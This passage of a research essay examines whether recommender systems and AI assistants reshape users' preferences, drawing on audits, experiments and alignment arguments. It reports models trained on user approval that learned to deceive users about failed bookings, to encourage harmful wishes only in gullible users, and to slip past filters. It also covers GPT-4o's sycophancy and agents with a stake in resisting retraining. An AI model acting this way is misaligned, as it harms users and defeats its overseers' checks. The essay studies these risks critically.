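A positive result means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations would have supplied. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos, and it grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half. Twenty more far-right videos widened the difference by roughly 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. For the heaviest viewers of far-right content, YouTube's recommendations were clearly less partisan than what they chose. The recommendations were also less partisan than viewers' choices after a run of several far-right videos, when one might expect an algorithm to overreact.

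The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a person's viewing changes. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a moderate viewer's. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, regardless of which history the bot had. The homepage adjusted more slowly, particularly after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

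From these results, Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, at least since 2019, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. The first part goes further than the method supports. The bots have no preferences for YouTube to change, because one replays a recording and the others follow a rule. The recording also comes from a person who had already been using YouTube, perhaps for years, so any tastes that person had acquired from YouTube count as the person's own preferences.

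Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man would have watched videos with an average slant of 0.05 if he had never seen a recommendation, but years of recommendations have moved him to 0.20. If YouTube now recommends videos averaging 0.12, the comparison with the bots gives a difference of 0.08, and the recommender looks like a moderating influence even though it made his viewing more slanted.

Milder recommendations needn't make people more moderate, either. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender polarised partisan users by showing them posts from the other side. An audit that scored only the posts would have counted this phase as a move towards the centre. Nothing suggests that YouTube does the same, but scoring videos doesn't measure their effect on viewers. Measuring that effect requires human participants, as in the randomised experiments that Liu and colleagues ran on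 their copy of YouTube.

The bot tests are much better evidence about the recommendation system. If YouTube steadily offered its most partisan viewers more partisan videos than they would choose, these tests should have detected it, but they showed the opposite. That counts against the popular view that the algorithm keeps recommending more extreme videos, though not against slower influence or influence before 2019.

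### How hard it is to leave a taste behind

A recommender could also influence people by making it hard for them to move on from old tastes. Someone who has tired of thrillers may have to ignore a great many of them before the system adjusts. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) proposed a measure of this effort, the *barrier to exit*, in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*.

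They start from a person's ratings. For each period, a person's apparent interest in a category is

interest = Σ (relevance of the item to the category × the person's rating)

The measure then uses two limits, set two standard deviations above and below the recent average. When somebody's interest falls from above the upper limit to below the lower one, this counts as a change of preference. The barrier to exit is the sum of the interest scores in between. If a reader's interest in thrillers passes through scores of 5, 4 and 3 on the way down, the barrier is 12, compared with 4 if it passes through a single score of 4.

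Rakova and Chowdhury illustrated the measure with one user of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test Shoshana Zuboff's theory that companies profit from shaping people's behaviour because this makes it easier to predict. Her theory closely resembles Russell's claim. After allowing for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over the two decades.

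If the ratings are taken at face value, it had become harder to leave a taste behind. But Amazon's recommender probably responds mostly to buying and browsing, and ratings are a poor proxy for those. People on Amazon rate books largely to advise other shoppers, while people on MovieLens rate films to get better recommendations. A reader could stop buying thrillers, and stop getting them recommended, without the ratings showing when either happened.

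The sample is also unusual. Of some 15 million people in the data, only about 50,000 had rated enough books and changed their ratings enough for the measure to apply. The sample therefore leaves out people who never moved on from an old taste, for whom the barrier would be highest. Rystrøm says the study is no "smoking gun".

A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't include recommendations. Even if Amazon recommended nothing, a reader who gradually lost interest in thrillers would have a high barrier, and one who dropped them overnight would have a low one. The rise might therefore reflect changes in who reviews books or how they review them. Rystrøm calls for measures that can compare commercial and non-commercial systems, and a barrier that rose on Amazon but not on a non-commercial site would be more suggestive. For an individual platform, the bots' forgetting time is a more direct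 measure, because it shows how the system responds to a known change in behaviour.

### What people say they want

Researchers can observe behaviour such as ratings, comments and viewing times, but they can also ask users what they think. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with the ones they would have seen in chronological order, and asked them about both. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected.

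Twitter's ranking was therefore promoting political posts for which people had no stated preference. This fits poorly with the idea that a recommender succeeds by making people want what it supplies. If Twitter had fully reshaped its users' tastes to suit its feed, we would expect them to have told the researchers that they liked the feed. A simpler reading is that hostile posts draw reactions from people who don't want more of them. A myopic system can fail to serve existing preferences in this way without changing them.

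This finding doesn't rule out other changes. People may dislike a post and still come away more hostile. Respondents here reported this, and Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X found it to a small degree. People's answers also may not fully reflect their tastes, since someone might be reluctant to admit enjoying an insult aimed at the other party.

When Milli and colleagues examined ranking posts by what people say they want, it reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but may have favoured posts that agreed with people's existing views. People might like a calmer feed even if it seldom showed them good arguments against their own opinions.

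### Users who train their feeds

Most recommenders treat a click or a "like" as a reaction to the item. But people know that the system records what they do, and some choose their actions to influence what it will show them later. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen and colleagues (2024) studied this with a music player they had built. They varied what they told participants about its algorithm and how much participants' actions affected later recommendations. They conclude that such strategic behaviour is common. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they behaved this way on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations.

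For a strategic user, the value of clicking has two parts:

value of a click = enjoyment now + effect on later recommendations

Suppose a woman would get 2 units of enjoyment from a celebrity gossip video but expects that clicking on it would fill her feed with gossip, which would reduce her later enjoyment by 3 units. She scrolls past, and the platform records a lack of interest. She is acting somewhat like a long-horizon system, because she gives up something now for a better feed later.

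Now suppose the company makes its recommender less sensitive to single clicks, so that the expected loss falls to 1. She starts watching gossip, which looks like a new interest in the platform's logs. A researcher comparing the logs from before and after the update might report a preference shift, though her taste for gossip has not changed. The same thing can happen in a randomised experiment if the treatment changes how the feed responds to people. On TipTop, the random feed no longer depended on what people did, so anyone who noticed had one less reason not to share a post they liked.

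Self-reports may exaggerate how often people act strategically, and a person who sometimes skips a song for strategic reasons probably clicks without thinking most of the time. Even so, users shape the system while it shapes them, and their clicks and refusals don't reliably show what they prefer. Strategic behavior is especially likely to distort a measure such as the barrier to exit, because someone trying to escape a category has a reason to rate it more harshly than they feel.

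### When a request and a click disagree

Meta has begun to offer people a more direct way to say what they want than skipping videos they would enjoy. Instagram first tested a control called Your Algorithm in October 2025. It shows people a list of topics that the system has inferred from their activity and lets them change it, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that the system learns from what people tap and watch, "but you don't really get to tell it what you want". Instagram has since tested conversational prompts, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*.

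Meta brought its Your Algorithm control to Facebook's main feed and short videos in October 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). When the control reached Instagram's main feed in June, people could not use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Many of the most popular replies to a later post by Mosseri asked for this option (Menon, *Instagram tests new ways for users to customise the 'Your Algorithm' setting*).

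What people request through topic settings can conflict with how they behave. The woman in the example might ask for less gossip and then click on the gossip that still gets through. The result depends on how the platform combines the two signals. Suppose it ranks by predicted engagement and subtracts a penalty for topics people have asked to see less of. Gossip starts with a score of 0.5 and chess with 0.3. A penalty of 0.1 leaves gossip on top at 0.4, so she would notice no change. A penalty of 0.3 lowers gossip to 0.2, below chess. But if her occasional clicks raise the prediction for gossip to 0.7, its score returns to 0.4 and her clicks have overridden her request. This can happen without her withdrawing the request or anyone at the company deciding to ignore it.

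It isn't obvious whether the platform should follow her clicks or her request. Research on self-control suggests she may click on gossip late at night and regret it, in which case the request is the better guide. Or she may have changed her mind and forgotten about the setting. The platform could ask her, much as Ashton and Franklin propose, rather than infer the answer from more clicks.

If a company sets the penalty by comparing engagement, it has a reason to keep the penalty small whenever following people's requests makes them use the product less. Social Media Today predicts that Meta won't let the controls reduce use much and that most people won't bother with them, but it gives no usage figures to support either prediction.

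Outsiders could adapt the bot method to test how long a request keeps affecting a feed. Two bots would build the same history of watching gossip, and one would then ask for less of it. Both would go on watching any gossip they were shown, and researchers would count how many videos it took for the difference between the feeds to disappear. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that YouTube gives somewhat different recommendations even to accounts with identical histories. Researchers would therefore need many pairs of bots, including some in which neither bot made a request, to measure how much feeds differ by chance. The bots' lack of tastes would help, because a consistent difference beyond chance could not come from a change in what they wanted.

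## Conversational assistants trained on users' approval

A recommender can change people only by showing them items that already exist, whereas a conversational assistant can write whatever text would change them. When someone asks Instagram for less gossip, the app re-sorts other people's posts, but when someone asks OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT about a quarrel with a friend, it writes a new reply. Such assistants run on language models, programs that generate text, which companies train partly on users' ratings.

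### A wider choice of actions

An assistant can choose any reply it is able to write, including one that leaves out a risk, casts doubt on a plan or falsely reports that a task is done. It may also have much more information about the person than a recommender does. A recommender has to infer people's worries from clicks, but people describe them to an assistant and explain their reasons. Each reply can then influence what the person asks for next.

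A thumbs-up is better evidence of what a user wants than a click, because it shows that they approved of the reply. But users can rate only what they can see, so a reply that hides a mistake may get a better rating than one that admits it. Encouragement that feels good when they rate it may also harm them later.

### Training on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely, and the new version went back for another round.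 The conversations lasted one or two turns and came from four settings:

| Setting | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
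| Advice on a first harmful step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. The original model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on harmful steps and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Google's Gemma-2 models also became much more harmful after the same training.

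In most of these settings, the model exploited what users already approved of. Users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement, so the model didn't have to change them. The advice setting is closer to Russell's claim. Its users were undecided, and if they took the harmful step and enjoyed it, they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore got higher ratings by changing what they did. But Williams and colleagues built in the pleasant outcome, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

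Not all users would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version of the therapy experiment in which only a minority of users were "gameable". The background descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everybody else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't reveal that these users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

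An invented example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users are independent and 20 are gameable. A candid reply wins approval from 80 per cent of the independent users and 30 per cent of the gameable ones, while an encouraging reply wins approval from 10 per cent of the independent users and 90 per cent of the gameable ones.

| Strategy | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
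|---|---|---|---|
| Always candid | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Always encouraging | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourage only the gameable | 784 | 18 | 802 |

A model that treats all users alike does far better by being candid, but one that can tell the groups apart does better still. The company would see approval rise by 1.5 per cent, and a tester who behaved like an independent user would see nothing wrong.

### Safeguards that failed

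Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since the trained model scored the same as the original when only 2 per cent of users were gameable.

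The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead asked users whether they really wanted to travel given the weather. The filter had trouble identifying this as harmful. A user who gives up the trip also withdraws the request, so a record of requests would not show that the assistant had failed to carry it out.

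Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is limited evidence of intent. Better evidence of intent is that the model gave different advice to two copies of the same user who differed only in how gullible they seemed.

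These experiments involved no real users. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues that did involve people, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. El and Zou (2025), who study language models that compete for audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*, are hopeful that findings from simulated people will carry over to real ones. Even if they do, we still would not know how many real users reward harmful advice. The experiments also do not show that long-term planning increases harm. When Williams and colleagues trained models over as many as ten steps, the training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The behaviour they found came almost entirely from pursuing approval within one or two turns.

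### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* is the usual term for excessive flattery of users or agreement with them.

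OpenAI trains its models with several *reward signals*, which score a reply on such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably made the sycophancy worse. In some cases, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse.

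User approval then influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use with those for the old version. The results looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because of users' reactions. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the 27th to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old version on the 28th.

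OpenAI's explanation is more direct evidence than companies usually give that training on approval contributed to an influence on users that nobody had asked for. But OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once and published no figures on how much each contributed. The episode also doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, since people may already have enjoyed flattery.

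OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people come to regret taking flattering advice. But a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what satisfies people, as it did in the simulations of recommenders. The outcome depends on what OpenAI measures and on whether users can judge, months later, how good the advice was.

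Both accounts show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly for users' approval. Neither mentions rewarding the model for time spent or return visits. But OpenAI compared patterns of use, among other measures, when it tested new versions, so engagement could affect which version it chose even if engagement was never a reward signal. This selection process has the same structure as the outer layer of training that Krueger and colleagues studied. How strongly it favours engagement depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to patterns of use, which neither account specifies.

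### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

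In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then compared flattering replies with critical ones. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. Those who used the flattering assistant felt 25 per cent more in the right afterwards and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the assistant's replies 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title.

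These figures overstate the effect of removing flattery. The researchers had told the other assistant to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from a dislike of being told off. People also only said whether they would return, which may differ from what they would actually do.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a fairer comparison by including a neutral assistant that offered several perspectives without taking sides. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those given an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

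People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family. The flattering assistant reduced this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. People who used it were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people around them, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

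Among the laboratory and live experiments on flattery, the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to showing a change in what people want, because it measured where they would choose to go for advice. But the effect was small, and the researchers measured it while people were still using the assistants, so it may not have lasted. Participants also used the assistants on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether flattered people would have come back more often on their own.

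In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent said they would most like to keep using the flattering one. Many said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. That share is well above the third expected by chance, though nearly half chose an assistant that didn't flatter them.

People may also like the effects of flattery more than flattery they can recognise. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of how sycophantic a chatbot was were almost uncorrelated with their intention to use it (−0.01). They were less willing to use chatbots that seemed obsequious and more willing to use those that seemed excited. If this holds for real use, training for return visits would favour warmth and enthusiasm over obsequiousness, and the remaining flattery would be harder to notice.

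### Wanting more and liking less

Return visits can be a misleading measure of how much people enjoy an assistant. Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler can want the next bet more and more while enjoying it less.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for such a separation among 2,028 British adults. Each talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers added or subtracted a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers, inside the language model as it wrote, to adjust how much the assistant tried to form a relationship. At one end of the scale the assistant joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences,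 and at the other it was cold and formal.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in all groups, but faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After the month, people who had used those versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking companionship from AI in future. A comparison group that had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

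People still found the relationship-seeking assistants slightly more engaging at the end, so these assistants did not produce wanting without liking. But wanting and liking changed in different directions. Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting their assistant more while liking it less, though this pattern appeared with the colder assistants too. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking assistant rather than a colder one, one more person would show this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional matters, the figure was one in 11.

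Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on mental health or loneliness. Some of the rise in sadness may reflect the end of the study, because most of it came in the final week. At the end, 44 per cent of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their assistant, but overall, those with relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those with colder ones.

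An increased interest in AI companionship is a change in what people say they want, and it would probably raise engagement if they acted on it, but the researchers did not check whether they did. The researchers also chose how warm each assistant would be, so the trial is only indirect evidence of what training might select. A moderately relationship-seeking assistant was the most appealing, and Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 moved towards that level. Training on approval could explain this trend, but so could designers who wanted a friendlier product.

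The results also complicate the advice to optimise for the long term, because the choice of long-term measure matters. After a month, the case for making the assistant warm would be weaker than it looked on the first day if the company measured how engaging people found it, but might be stronger if the company measured how much they wanted to come back.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that another four-week trial, by Fang and colleagues, found no significant effect of the kinds of chatbot use it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

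### Persuasion on instruction

An assistant may also change people's minds because somebody has told it to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, on how well AI can do this. The researchers were mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again.

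Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved them by about 13. Debaters who then practised against the AI reached 9.7, which was not a significant improvement. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised donations by 21 pence per person, while canvassers raised them by 7.

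The AI systems' persuasive advantage over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information they provide. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

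Most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation of about 14 minutes can therefore have a small effect that lasts for months, at least on people's views on policy, though the changes in those views may reflect new beliefs rather than new preferences.

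Knowing a user well may add less to an assistant's influence than one would expect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on personalised persuasion. One study found that messages fitted to someone's psychological profile worked significantly better, while a larger one found only small effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the assistant a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to liking or attachment. Even if personal knowledge adds little to persuasion on average, it could still help an assistant find the few people who are easy to exploit, as it did in the simulation by Williams and colleagues.

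Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to protect them. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice had the same effect on people's judgement whether they believed it came from a person or an AI system. Telling them the machine's purpose may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew its purpose was to persuade them, even though nearly all its claims were accurate. This supports treating covertness as part of manipulation. However, a company can only disclose a purpose it knows about. It knows the instructions it has written, but it may not know about a strategy its model has learned from ratings.

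In the persuasion experiments, as in the laboratory games in which researchers trained a system to steer people's choices, people set the aim. The experiments show what an assistant can do for a campaign or company that uses it, but not that training on users' approval leads it to promote a cause. The GPT-4o episode is evidence about the effects of that training, but the model flattered users rather than trying to win them over to a cause.

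Advertising could combine the two. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots moved people to make purchases. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update don't discuss advertising, but it could alter the incentive. Suppose a company rewards an assistant for users' approval and, slightly, for sales of a sponsor's phone. A full comparison of phones and one that omits the best rival might win equal approval, because users can't see what is missing. If the second sells more of the sponsor's phones, even a tiny reward for sales will favour it, even if no one told the assistant to leave the rival out.

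## What would change with a superintelligent agent that has its own preferences

An assistant that flatters users for approval or favours a sponsor's phone serves an aim that a company chose. A *superintelligent agent*, a system far better than people at planning and almost every other kind of thinking, might also have aims that nobody chose for it. Here, a machine has a preference if it reliably picks one kind of outcome over another, whether or not it feels anything. Nobody has built such an agent, so the case that it would shape what people want rests on assumptions, some of which researchers can test on today's language models.

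### From preferring a task to shaping the request

The argument has four steps:

1. The agent ranks outcomes, including which requests it receives.
2. People's requests depend on what they want, what they know and what they think is possible.
3. The agent can predict how its behaviour will affect these things, and it can change them.
4. It can therefore get more of what it prefers by influencing what people ask for, and it will do so unless the influence costs it more than it gains.

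As a formula, the agent maximises

score = Σ P(request | the agent's behaviour) × value of that request to the agent

where the sum runs over all the requests it might receive. The cost in the fourth step could be effort, the risk of getting caught, or the agent's own dislike of manipulating people, if it has one.

An obedient agent would still have this incentive. Suppose a woman gives an assistant one job a day, asking it to sort a list half the time and to explain an idea the other half. It does every job well, but it values an explanation at 1 and a sorted list at 0, so it can expect a score of 50 over 100 days. Then it starts adding a note to each sorted list on how to do the job in a spreadsheet, and ending each explanation with a puzzle that invites another question. If she now asks for explanations on 80 days out of 100, its score rises to 80. It has still followed every instruction,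 and the spreadsheet note may even have helped her. Obedience may strengthen the incentive, because an agent that could refuse jobs it didn't value would have an easier way to avoid them.

The agent could have a reason to manipulate users without having a favourite kind of task. In *User manipulation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a general AI system that takes instructions and wants to carry them out successfully. He argues that, by default, it will expect more success in futures where its instructions are easier, which gives it a reason to bring those futures about.

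The essay *Optimisation in manipulating humans* finds the same problem in the seemingly safe rule of pursuing any goal to the extent that people agree to it. Suppose a system expects to score 95 points if people ask it to tidy a stamp collection and 40 if they ask it to cure a disease, so it gains if they choose stamps. If its designers triple all scores for curing the disease, that goal becomes worth 120 points, and the system gains if people choose the cure. The scale is arbitrary and should not affect what people want. The essay therefore calls a process for learning people's values honest if the values people end up with don't depend sensitively on the ones the system started with.

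A recommender trained on engagement favors chess videos over football videos only if they produce more engagement. Its designers set that target and can change it. They may be unable to change an agent's preferences that arose as a by-product of training, because no part of the reward specifies them. The fourth question, whether training selected the influence, also becomes less decisive. A recommender learns to change people only if its training rewards doing so, but an agent that plans could work out the strategy itself and use it the first time it was useful.

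### Four differences from a feed

The agent might have a much better model of people. In the earlier two-item example, people at first clicked B less than A, but each showing of B had a 0.1 chance of permanently doubling a person's probability of clicking it. If a better model of people let the agent raise that chance to 0.5, always showing B would get 0.8n − 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) clicks over n steps.

| Chance of a change per showing | Showings on which B gets fewer clicks than A | Step at which B's total moves ahead | Clicks in 20 steps (always A: 10) |
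|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 7th | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3rd | 15.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2nd | 15.6 |

Changing the user now produces a net gain in engagement from the third step instead of the seventh. A much less patient system would also change the user, because the discount factor at which B becomes worthwhile falls from about 0.77 to 0.4. The influence would be harder to detect too, because the system would give up immediate engagement for only one showing. The 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has measured how far better modelling would raise the real figure.

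An agent could also act in more ways than a feed, which reorders what other people have made. An agent that manages files, books travel and negotiates with suppliers can change the options themselves. If it preferred one company's software, it could arrange an office's files so that using anything else took an extra hour, and the staff would start asking for that company's product. An agent with enough control over people's options could therefore change what they ask for without changing their tastes, and a study that measured only tastes would miss the effect.

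There is little direct evidence on how well current models could influence people on their own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of the model's ability to run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed too easy to measure the model's full ability.

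Longer planning horizons make slow influence worthwhile. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) proves this for a simple case in which an action changes a person permanently. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best the system could get without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change, even if doing so lowers its reward at first. But a longer horizon also gives an agent reason to avoid influence that backfires later. Clickbait gets clicks but erodes trust over time, so an agent that expected to deal with people for decades would have a reason to avoid it. This would discourage influence that people come to resent, but not influence that they come to approve of.

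Finally, an agent might keep the same goals in every setting. A recommender pursues its target on one app, and the company can replace that target in the next update. An agent that brought the same preference to millions of conversations could push all those users slightly in the same direction. It would also have a stake in requests about itself, such as a request to accept retraining. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that wants to improve itself and therefore, by default, wants its programmers not to interfere.

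### Whose judgement should count

An agent with no preferences of its own, built only to satisfy people, could still have an incentive to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her earlier self.

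To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an action a moves the world from state s to state s′ and earns a reward. They add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. The reward becomes

R_θ(s, a, s′)

so the same event can be good by one θ and bad by another. The system's actions can change θ as well as s. If no single way of behaving is best by every θ that the person could reach, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide whose judgement counts.

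In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, each showing is worth −100. The first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new preferences each further showing is worth +100. If the system adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three. It therefore gains by converting him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

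Carroll and colleagues examine eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| What the system maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | It rewards converting Bob |
| The person's final judgement of everything that happened | It rewards any influence that the person ends up endorsing, even over a single step |
| The judgement of the person as they were at the start | It resists changes of mind, and can still lead people into lives they come to hate |
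| The judgements the person would have made without the system | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| The person's judgement at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The person's next judgement only | It still rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| The judgement of one version of the person that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose that version, and the system may still push the person away from it |
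| An outcome that no version of the person considers worse than having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A recommender trained on long-term engagement resembles the first row. An assistant trained on people's ratings of finished replies resembles the second. The reply can influence people before they rate it, which may help explain why assistants flatter.

A system in the third row can keep pushing someone toward a life he hates, even though this row looks safest because the system gains nothing directly by changing opinions it won't consult again. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a young man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still acts on the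 preferences he had as a young man.

The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, which permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would be at least as satisfied as without the system. Only leaving Bob alone passes this test, because his two versions want opposite things.

Some of these objectives reward influence that people may not want, and others prevent changes that they might be glad of. A designer can't tell which kind of change is involved from the numbers alone. The same −100 and +100 used for the conspiracy theories could also describe good teaching, such as piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves.

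These are toy examples, and they assume the system already knows how people's judgements change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion stronger, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. They are still cautiously optimistic, since people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. An agent with its own preferences would add a further objective, which need not give weight to anyone's judgement except as a means to the agent's ends.

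### Two versions of the warning

Russell's passage about recommenders, which zdgroff quotes, ends with "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do." On this account, a more intelligent system would be better at pursuing the objective people gave it. It would need no new motive, so the danger comes from giving it the wrong objective.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence would probably have alien preferences to which people were unimportant, and that it would drive humanity extinct (summarised in Johnson (2026), *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*). Such an agent would have a reason to shape people's requests only while those requests still determined what it could do.

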